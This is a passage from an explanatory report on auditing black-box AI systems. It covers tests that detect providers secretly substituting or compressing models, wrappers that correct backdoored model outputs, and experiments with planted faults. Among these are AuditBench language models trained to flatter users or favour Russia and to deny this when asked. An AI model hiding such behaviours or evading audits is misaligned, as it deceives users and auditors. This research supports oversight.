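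The test statistic is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the interface match at 14, and one answer from each matches at 10. The statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10, or 6. If both ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor repeatedly mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of at least 6, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that both run the same model.

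Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed and watermarked versions of five open models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. They then tested 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if it matched the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and 11 matched neither. The outputs of some endpoints differed from those of the published weights as much as a different model's would have. The test can't show whether the cause was compression, a software error or another model.

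Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to commercial models, and warns that a pass doesn't guarantee that a service is running the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Only the developers have the weights of these commercial models, so the paper used the official interface in place of the reference copy.

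### Why benchmark scores are a weak test

A customer could instead run a benchmark, such as a set of exam questions, through the interface and compare the score with the published one. But compressed and original models score nearly the same on standard benchmarks, so this can take many questions. Suppose the original answers 70% of questions correctly and the compressed version 69%. The customer would need about 33,000 independent questions for each model to detect this difference with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the provider sends only a tenth of requests to the compressed version, the difference shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, and the customer needs about a hundred times as many questions.

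A score also discards most of the information in the answers, since two models can get the same questions wrong in different ways. In one comparison by Gao and colleagues, one version of Llama wrote incorrect code and another wrote nonsense. Both had low accuracy, but the MMD between them was large. A dishonest provider can also easily recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model.

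### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that uses ordinary prompts and sends each one to the interface only once, which makes the audit harder to recognise. It works as follows:

1. The auditor draws 100 prompts from real conversations between users and a chatbot, and gets one answer to each from the interface.
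2. The reference copy generates 100 answers to each prompt, with the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is) and the same maximum length.
3. The auditor uses the reference copy to score every answer. At each position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4, or about 0.45.
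4. For each prompt, the auditor calculates the fraction of the 100 reference answers that score below the interface's answer, and breaks ties at random. If 37 score below it, the result is 0.37.
5. The auditor tests whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the interface runs the claimed model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers. It is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so about ten of the 100 fractions should fall between 0 and 0.1, ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. This holds for every prompt, however predictable its answers are, so the auditor can combine results from different prompts. If a substitute produces unlikely words more often than the claimed model, too many fractions will be close to 1, and if it produces them less often, too many will be close to 0.

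For the last step, the auditor sorts the n fractions as r<sub>(1)</sub> ≤ … ≤ r<sub>(n)</sub> and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r<sub>(i)</sub>)².

The sum compares each fraction with the value it would have if the fractions were evenly spread. When the null hypothesis is true, ω² exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time.

The test can miss a substitute model whose answers differ from the claimed model's but have the same distribution of scores. Zhu and colleagues compared five ways of scoring answers and chose the one that best separated the models they tried.

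### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can save money and attract less attention by diverting only some requests. If it sends a fraction q of them to a substitute, the answers follow the mixture

(1 − q) × claimed model + q × substitute.

If q is 10% and every diverted answer scores higher than all 100 reference answers to the same prompt, ω² would still average only about 0.5 with 100 prompts, barely above the threshold. A real substitute's answers are much less distinctive than that.

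Zhu and colleagues measured power for values of q from 0 to 100% and averaged the results. A test that could not detect the substitute would still have an average power of about 5% because of false alarms. The table compares the rank-based test with the MMD test, each using 100 queries to the interface.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Average power, rank-based test | Average power, MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
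| Gemma 2 9B | 4-bit version | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit version | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit version | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8-bit version | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8-bit version | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 8-bit version | 5% | 9% |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit compression. The rank-based test was much better at detecting when the provider had secretly told the model to ignore its safety rules, with an average power of 86% to 90%.

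The rank-based test rejected Llama 3.2 3B at the commercial providers Nebius and Novita in more than 95% of repeated trials. When the researchers ran the same model on a different type of graphics processor in their own laboratory, the test rejected it in 9% of trials, a little above the intended 5%. The MMD test rejected Mistral 7B at another provider in every trial because the interface left out the space at the start of each answer, while the rank-based test rejected that endpoint in only 19% of trials.

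Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider that knows how the test works and diverts to another model only the prompts least likely to reveal the substitution.

With two rounds of queries, the smallest diverted share that *KBF* (2026) could detect with 95% power was 22% when Kimi-K2 replaced Gemini, and 55% when GLM-5 replaced Claude Sonnet. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that calculates in advance how many queries an audit needs. The method can also estimate the diverted share if the substitute is one of the models it already has on file.

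### Honest providers with different settings

The rank-based test assumes that the auditor knows the provider's settings. Honest providers choose different temperatures, rules for excluding unlikely words, repetition penalties and standing instructions, usually without documenting them. They also run different software, which can change the output even when the weights and settings are the same. An auditor who compares an interface with a single reference distribution may therefore accuse an honest provider of serving a different model.

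*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tests the broader null hypothesis that the claimed model produced the answers under at least one of 16 to 19 legitimate settings, with the number depending on the model and the type of request. The interface only has to return text, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights.

The method relies on a difference between honest settings and substitution. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat more surprising to the claimed model, while a substitute that handles a few requests produces a few very surprising answers among many normal ones. For each answer, the auditor calculates

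z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²).

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives it. H<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>t</sub>² are the mean and variance of that surprisal when the claimed model chooses the token. If an answer has a total surprisal of 38, and the claimed model's own answers would average 24 with a standard deviation of 4, then z = (38 − 24)/4 = 3.5.

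The auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8 and keeps the temperature that makes them add up to almost zero. This removes most of the shift that affects all the answers together. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor simulates honest audits under every setting in the family and picks a number that these audits exceed at most 5% of the time, even under the least favourable setting. For 200 short answers from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7, so eight or more such answers counted as evidence of substitution.

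Mei and colleagues required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on every honest endpoint. The highest rate among the 26 endpoints they tested was 6.9%. When they left repetition and similar penalties out of the family, the rate for one endpoint, run by the model's own developer, rose to 26.9%. They had classified endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short test of the temperature setting, so these are false-alarm rates only if the endpoints really served the claimed model.

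The next table shows the power for some of the substitutes. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model and substitute | Answers | 5% diverted, 200 requests | 10% diverted, 200 requests | 25% diverted, 200 requests | 10% diverted, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper Gemma 4 model | short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
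| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release | short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release | long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |

Close relatives of the claimed model are the hardest to detect. If the provider diverts 10% of 200 requests, only 20 answers come from the substitute. With a threshold of 7, the test detects the substitution only if at least eight of those 20 look very surprising, or fewer if some answers from the claimed model do too. The table shows results for the previous release as served by one outside provider. When the researchers took its long answers from the developer's own platform instead, the test's power never exceeded 7%, even with 25% of 400 requests diverted.

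All these figures come from simulated audits. The substitutes' answers came from real services, but a local copy with default settings generated the rest, so the power against a real provider with unusual settings could differ.

With the same family of settings and 200 requests, adapted versions of the rank-based and MMD tests had no power against 10% diversion to the main substitutes. Their thresholds had to be high enough to pass every honest setting, and the effect of a small diverted share fell below them. The rank-based test may still be useful to an auditor who knows the provider's exact settings, because that auditor can use a lower threshold.

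The family of legitimate settings also determines what counts as substitution. Mei and colleagues included versions with 8-bit and 4-bit weights in the family, whereas Zhu and colleagues treated both as substitutes. A customer who paid for the uncompressed model would have to remove the compressed versions from the family before running the audit.

### Comparing an interface with its own past answers

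Without a reference copy, an auditor can record the interface's answers and compare later answers with them. If answers recorded during an audit differ from later ones, the audit's results may no longer apply, for example because the provider altered the model. Accidental changes matter too, as in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

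Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), who describe those bugs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a way to monitor an interface that uses few tokens and needs only the text it returns. At temperature zero, a model is supposed to choose the most likely next token every time. For some prompts, which they call border inputs, two tokens are almost equally likely, and tiny variations in the computation decide between them. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token.

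An auditor might send each of five border inputs three times, where each input has two equally likely answers. If the model hasn't changed, all three answers to a given input match a quarter of the time, and this happens for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks. The researchers found border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that got different answers. They found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In tests on altered open models, a randomly chosen changed model looked more different from the original than an unchanged one did about 90% of the time. Hourly monitoring at that accuracy would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI listed one of these changes in its public change log. It had redirected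 requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

If the interface returns token probabilities, monitoring can be even cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token of each answer. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. When they asked four providers about earlier cases, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method needs access to token probabilities (grey-box access), which only 23% of the endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter offered.

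Frequent checks need a strict threshold. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead adds up evidence from successive checks and reports a change once the total is strong enough. Each check uses 800 short requests. In controlled trials, the system detected a new model, new software and 8-bit compression at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. When it reported a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Output monitoring alone could not have distinguished the hardware move from a new model.

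Monitoring also can't show that the first recorded version was the one the provider promised. A provider that has served a 4-bit version since its first day will have a stable record. If several providers offer the same model, the auditor can compare them, as Leshin and colleagues do, and look for an outlier. But the outlier could be the only provider serving the original model, if all the others have compressed it.

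## Correcting outputs without changing the model

A bank that has confirmed which model it is getting may still find that the model makes mistakes. The bank can't retrain the model and may not know where the mistakes are, but it can put a wrapper around the model. For some tasks, the wrapper can work out the answer to a question from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen questions. For others, it can at least detect that some answers are unreliable and withhold them.

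### Checking and correcting ordinary programs

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers. A checker takes one input and can query the program any number of times. It almost always accepts the program's output if the program is right on every input, and almost always rejects it if the output for that input is wrong. A checker for division, for example, could multiply the program's answer by the divisor and compare the result with the number being divided. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (1996), Blum and Wasserman suggested building checkers and correctors into hardware and software to guard against arithmetic errors like the one in Intel's Pentium processor.

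A checker can reject a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to find the right answer for some functions. Their self-correctors use a program that is right on most inputs to compute the right answer on any input, with high probability.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that results wrap around to 0 on reaching n. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs. Suppose n is one million and the user wants 274 + 518. If that pair is one of the faulty inputs, asking again gives the same wrong answer, so the wrapper takes a detour:

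1. It picks a random number u, say 631,000.
2. It asks the program for 274 + u and gets 631,274.
3. It asks for 518 − u and gets 369,518, after wrapping around.
4. It asks the program to add these two results. The sum is 1,000,792, which wraps around to 792.
5. It repeats all this with new values of u and returns the majority answer.

The random number cancels out, so an attempt gives the right answer whenever the program handles all three queries correctly. If the program independently has a 15% chance of failing on each query, this happens in 0.85³, or about 61%, of attempts. The table shows how often a majority vote would fail in the worst case, where all the wrong attempts agree.

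| Attempts | Queries | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 11 | 33 | 22% |
| 101 | 303 | 1% |
| 501 | 1,503 | about 1 in 9 million |

The independence assumption is essential. Suppose the program is instead wrong whenever the first number is 274. This affects only one input in a million, but it spoils step 2 for every u, so repetition doesn't help.

Some functions allow a correction that works for any pattern of faults. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains the method for a program that computes remainders. To find the remainder of 1,000 divided by 7, the wrapper splits 1,000 at random into two parts, such as 387 and 613. The program returns remainders of 2 and 4, which the wrapper adds to get 6. The parts are drawn from a large range, and their sum wraps around at the end of it, so each part is equally likely to be any number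 in the range. If the program is wrong on a fifth of the range, each query has a one-in-five chance of hitting a fault, wherever the faults are. An attempt therefore fails at most two-fifths of the time, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

The user can also test whether the program is right often enough without knowing any correct remainders. One way is to pick two random numbers and check that their remainders add up to the remainder of their sum. A program that always returns 0 would pass this test, so the user also checks that adding 1 to a number adds 1 to its remainder. Both tests use metamorphic relations like those an auditor might use on the loan classifier, but here passing them is enough to show that the program is mostly right.

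### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Like the faulty program, a model with a backdoor is right on most inputs and wrong on some that the user can't identify. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, but this doesn't rule out correcting the outputs, because a self-corrector doesn't need to detect the faults. The 2024 paper compares self-correction to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

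The paper defines the guarantee by comparison with a clean model g, which depends only on the true labels and not on the model that the provider supplied. For a task with numerical answers, the wrapper has to meet two conditions:

- Its answers must be accurate on average.
- For every input x*, including one that an attacker picked, its answer must be within a small margin δ of g(x*), except with negligible probability.

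A malicious trainer then has little influence over what the wrapper returns. The corrected answer can still be wrong, because the clean model makes mistakes too, but the trainer can't direct those mistakes at a chosen applicant. The correction also has to use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could discard the supplied model and train their own.

### The linear case

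Suppose the true credit score is close to a linear function of the applicant's details, as in a simple scoring model. Splitting the applicant into two random parts, as with remainders, doesn't work. Incomes don't wrap around, so the second part might have a negative income, and its distribution would depend on x*, which the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use points on a straight line through x*:

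1. The wrapper draws a random point x from the set of possible applicants.
2. It extends the line from x* through x to the edge of the set and picks a second point x′ on that line. It chooses the distance from x* so that x′, taken by itself, is also uniformly distributed over the set.
3. It queries the model at both points. A linear function is straight along any line, so the wrapper can extend the two answers back to x*.
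4. It discards the pair if the points were too close together for a reliable estimate.
5. It repeats this many times and returns the median estimate.

In step 2, the wrapper samples a distance r from the centre with probability proportional to r<sup>n−1</sup>, where n is the number of details. A uniformly random position on the line would select nearby points too often, because in many dimensions nearly all the volume lies far from the centre. In a 20-dimensional ball, only about one point in a million is within half the radius.

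If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate in step 3 is

(1 − λ)f(x) + λf(x′), with λ = r/(r − r′),

where f is the supplied model. Suppose the model gives a score of 620 at distance 0.8 and 615 at distance 0.9. The score falls by 5 points over a distance of 0.1, so it must be 40 points higher at x*, which makes 660. The formula gives the same result, with λ = −8.

Each query, taken alone, describes a typical applicant, so a backdoor on rare inputs will seldom affect it. The method allows both the supplied model and the linear function to miss the true labels by more than the permitted error on up to 1% of inputs. At most 32% of the pairs that survive step 4 are then unreliable, which is too small a share to corrupt the median. The wrapper needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. Learning a linear function from scratch, by contrast, takes a number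 of labelled cases proportional to n.

However, extending a line magnifies small errors. If the two scores in the example were each off by one point in opposite directions, the estimate would be off by 17 points. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the true label on 99% of inputs. With n = 20 details and a margin of δ = 10 points, the model must be within a fortieth of a point, which no real credit model achieves. A second version of the method uses labelled data to estimate and subtract any systematic bias that the trainer introduced. Its errors grow a little more slowly with n, but it assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

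### What the true labels must look like

The paper covers two other kinds of task. If the true labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, the wrapper queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a curve through the answers. This magnifies errors by a factor of up to about (nd²)<sup>d</sup>, which grows very quickly with d.

The other kind has yes/no inputs and includes decision trees that test only a few inputs for each applicant. Any function of yes/no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The method applies if every parity in the sum has a fairly large weight. The user queries the supplied model to find these parities, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the trainer has almost no influence on the result. The method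 produces a complete clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. For a tree that tests at most four inputs per applicant, every weight is at least 1/8, and the theorem holds even if the supplied model is wrong for about one applicant in 9,200.

All three results assume something about the true labels, but nothing about how the trainer built the model. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample of labelled cases. It is harder to check that repayment follows a simple rule. The theorems also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, but real applicants are not, since high incomes tend to go with long credit histories.

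Without an assumption about the labels, correcting a model's outputs can't take less data than learning from scratch. Suppose a separate coin flip determined whether each possible applicant would repay. The model's answers about other applicants would then carry no information about x*, and a user could do no better than build a table of the answers seen so far. Goldwasser and colleagues show that ordinary labelled cases would fill such a table almost as fast as queries, even if the supplied model were perfect.

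They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models. One obstacle is finding a relation that expresses the answer to one question through the answers to random others. For decades, experts derived these relations by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, automated the search and found relations for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. One of these functions is the sigmoid σ, which many neural networks use to turn a number into a value between 0 and 1. For any r,

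σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

A user could therefore correct a faulty sigmoid routine by querying it at random points. But the team could verify the relation against the sigmoid's known formula. Nobody has a formula for the correct answer to a loan application or a chatbot prompt, so a relation found in the model's answers might only describe its mistakes.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

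Randomised smoothing is a more practical wrapper for ordinary classifiers. It makes many copies of the applicant's details, adds small random amounts to each, queries the model on all of them and returns the most common decision. This protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to get a different answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change the vote can withstand. Suppose the noise in each detail is normally distributed with standard deviation σ (no longer the sigmoid), and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets "approve". The vote then stays at "approve" for every application within a distance of

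σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, if one unit of income is $10,000, σ is 0.25 and p is 95%, the distance is about 0.41. Changing only the income by less than about $4,100 can't overturn the decision. In practice, the user estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

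The smoothing certificate guarantees that small changes to an application won't reverse the vote, but not that the vote is correct. With an honestly trained model, most answers near a typical application are usually right, so the vote is too. But a malicious trainer can make the model wrong on every application close to a chosen applicant's. The vote is then wrong, and the certificate still guarantees that small changes won't reverse it.

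Such a neighbourhood can be too small to show up in an accuracy test. In 20 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the radius of the full set of inputs contains only one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of its volume. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can also defeat smoothing by tampering with the data that an honest training procedure uses. Their own wrapper avoids the problem by querying random points across the whole input space. Smoothing can still stop some backdoors. In the "profile-cleaning" scheme, for instance, noise in the unimportant digits of the loan amount would invalidate the signature, so the honest classifier would decide.

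### Withholding an answer on disagreement

If the user can't correct an answer, the wrapper can query the model several times and withhold the answer when the replies conflict. The bank does this when it passes applications with conflicting replies to a loan officer.

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Three independent replies are all correct 72.9% of the time and all wrong 0.1% of the time. In the remaining 27% of cases the replies disagree, and the wrapper withholds the answer. About one in 730 released answers is wrong, compared with one in ten without the wrapper. The section on audits of systems in use reports a measured gain on a model that ships with a consumer device.

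Comparing replies works because the errors vary from one reply to the next. If the model has learned a false fact and repeats it every time, the replies agree and the wrapper releases the error. A loan classifier would pass any number of identical repeats, so the bank changes how it rounds the dollar amounts each time. This can expose a decision that depends on a few dollars, but not one that depends on the applicant's employer, because every variant has the same employer code.

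Consistent errors can be common. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system that samples eight answers to each medical exam question and, if they disagree, looks up documents and votes again. With a small open 8-billion-parameter model, the first vote was unanimous on 746 MedQA benchmark questions, and 100 of those votes (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous votes were wrong. Rules based only on the votes can't distinguish these errors from correct unanimous answers.

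Wang and colleagues therefore measured whether the eight explanations behind each unanimous vote supported one another. They then gave the model documents containing arguments against its answer and let it vote again. Wrong answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for correct ones, so most wrong answers did not change. By combining the two tests, the system could answer just over half of the unanimous questions with an observed error rate of 9%. Its statistical guarantee set a limit of 15%, which is higher than the error rate of MedQA's unanimous votes before any filtering. The guarantee also requires labelled questions from the same distribution as users' questions.

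Another approach is to ask several models, since a fault in one may be absent from the others. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a version with a proof. The user has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The wrapper draws an answer from a random model and calculates how likely each of the k models was to produce it. It releases the answer with probability

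(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities),

and otherwise draws another. After R unsuccessful rounds, it gives no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third has a backdoor that makes it write a particular piece of insecure code half the time. The safe models each write it once in 10,000 times. If the code comes up, the wrapper releases it with a probability of about 0.06%. If the models give an answer probabilities of 20%, 25% and 30%, the wrapper releases it 90% of the time. Over R rounds, the chance of releasing an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, so ten rounds would limit the risk of releasing this insecure code to 0.1%.

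The wrapper needs the probability of a complete answer under every model, which requires grey-box access. Safe models also phrase long answers differently from one another, so their probabilities may overlap very little, in which case the wrapper withholds most answers. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to get past the wrapper. But Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), because some work on many models at once.

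## Experiments with planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a deployed model, so nobody can say what share of them an audit found. Experimenters therefore plant a fault in a model and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what they did. They also need models without a planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who called every model faulty would be right every time.

### Flawed predictions for stroke patients

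Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used the records of 19,435 patients from an international stroke trial. Each record lists 25 details from the day the patient joined, such as age, blood pressure, symptoms and hours since the stroke. The two outcomes to predict were death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained four models on the patients who joined earliest: a logistic regression, a small neural network, and two kinds of model that add up many small step functions.

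The models report risk in log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a patient with risk p. Liu and Yang made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

- The first copy underestimates the log-odds of a subgroup by 1.0, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. In one case the subgroup was women who had lost half their field of vision.
- The second copy reverses the effect of an established risk factor. In one case, older patients seemed less likely to die.
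- The third copy has a step with no medical basis. In one case, the log-odds of death jumped by 1.0 once systolic blood pressure passed 159.

Together with the eight originals, this made 32 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each three times. Astra could write Python code to send invented patients to the model and analyse the predictions, but it couldn't see inside the model. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 pieces of code. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the reports before the first audit, and a program applied them.

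Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, whose reversed effect was only 0.29 on the log-odds scale. The other reversed effects were 0.44 or larger. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result amounts to success on 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

A short script, also limited to queries, found all 24 flaws. It was written to look for the three kinds of flaw involved and was given a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. But Astra's instructions also asked for subgroups, wrong directions and steps, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind of fault it wasn't told to look for. The interface also made the task easier by returning exact log-odds instead of just "high risk" or "low risk".

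### Surrogates written by a language model

Astra also wrote a formula as a surrogate for each model. The formula could contain multiples of single inputs, products of two inputs, and hinge terms such as β max(x − k, 0), which stay at zero until x reaches k. For example, 0.03 × age + 0.05 × max(age − 70, 0) adds 0.03 to the log-odds for each year of age up to 70, and 0.08 for each year after that.

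The usual measure of how well a surrogate s reproduces a model f is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − s(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the model's average prediction. A perfect surrogate gets 1, and one that always gives the average gets 0. Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 on patients who joined the trial later. A formula that an analyst fitted by ordinary regression got 0.959. But Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so they would be hard for a doctor to read.

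A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss the flaw. Suppose the log-odds have a variance of 2 across patients, and the model underestimates them by 1.0 for 6% of patients. The flaw then accounts for about 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056 of that variance, or 2.8%. A surrogate that left out the flaw but was otherwise perfect would still have an R² of about 0.97. An auditor who relies on a surrogate therefore has to look for patterns in the surrogate's errors.

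A faithful surrogate can also reproduce noise. Astra flagged 601 relationships in the eight original models as ones a doctor wouldn't expect. Only 11% of them held in the patients who joined later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Long lists of problems

Astra reported many problems besides the planted flaws. The program could check 1,089 reports, and 655 of them (60%) failed. To pass, a report usually had to describe an effect of at least 0.25 in the model's average behaviour. Liu and Yang reviewed the failures and found that 412 described real effects below that size. Another 79 described something the model did for at least 5% of patients. They could not find what the remaining 164 described in the model. Those 164 were 15% of the reports the program could check.

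Models without a planted flaw received more reports than the others, with an average of 17.3 per audit against 10.0. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of these models. Knowing only that Astra reported problems in a model is therefore almost useless, because it does so for nearly every model.

The order of the list was more informative. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw came first. In the audits of models without a planted flaw, the first problem passed the check only 6 times out of 24. An auditor who checks only the first problem, using further queries, would therefore confirm a problem in at least 94% of audits of models with a planted flaw and 25% of audits of models without one. If half of all models had a flaw of this kind, a confirmed first problem would raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 79%. Some of the six problems confirmed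 in models without a planted flaw may be real defects that the models learned from the data.

### Queries compared with weights

Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two original neural networks with the weights available to Astra's code. The surrogates' mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

Two networks are too few to settle much, but the same researchers had already made the comparison using simulated patients in *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026). They planted relationships in networks of up to 38,401 weights. When Astra could run code, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts and measured its strength about as accurately through queries as with the weights. Another network was trained on labels that omitted some deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found this group in all six audits, including three that used only queries.

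Weights were much less useful when Astra couldn't run code and had to work from numbers printed in the prompt. In networks with 3,457 weights, it recovered one kind of planted relationship in only one of three attempts. Astra wrote in its replies that it couldn't carry out the calculation it had planned.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted faults through the training data instead of adding them to the output. Their small networks use a protocol with four rules to decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. In some networks' training data, one rule applied only when another did too, so the network learned to ignore it. Other networks learned a shifted threshold or a hidden trigger. Claude Opus 5.5, reading the weights without any tools, named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty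 networks. Using at most 150 queries and no weights, it tried five networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold and found the fault in all five, faster than by reading the weights. With each method, it found only one of the three triggers.

A much simpler method did better than both. The protocol could be written as a program, so the researchers ran about 400,000 test requests through every network and compared the answers with the protocol's. This separated all the faulty networks, including those with triggers, from the healthy ones in 0.4 seconds. A clever auditor is most useful when nobody can write the specification this precisely.

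### Language models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults that are harder to quantify. They gave versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing how the model behaves. The researchers then trained each model not to admit the behaviour when asked, using either a milder or a stricter method. The combinations of behaviour, planting method and concealment method give 56 models.

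The auditor was a program in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned tests, ran them and interpreted the answers. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's standing instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The table gives the success rate over all 56 models, with 16 investigations of each model with each tool.

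| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | ordinary chat |
| Text completion, many varied prompts | 58.0% | the model continues raw text outside the chat format |
| User sampling, many varied prompts | 53.2% | the model writes the user's next message |
| Prefilling, many varied prompts | 51.6% | the auditor writes the start of the model's answer |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% | ordinary chat |
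| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | changes to the model's activations |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote varied prompts and returned all the results to the investigator. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same tools scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues call these tools black-box because they don't read the model's internals. But an ordinary chat interface offers none of the three, so the 35.5% is the relevant comparison for an auditor limited to one. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a large set of varied prompts would help in plain chat. The closest test used conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool whose standard scenarios were mostly about sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involved.

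### How the planting affected the audit

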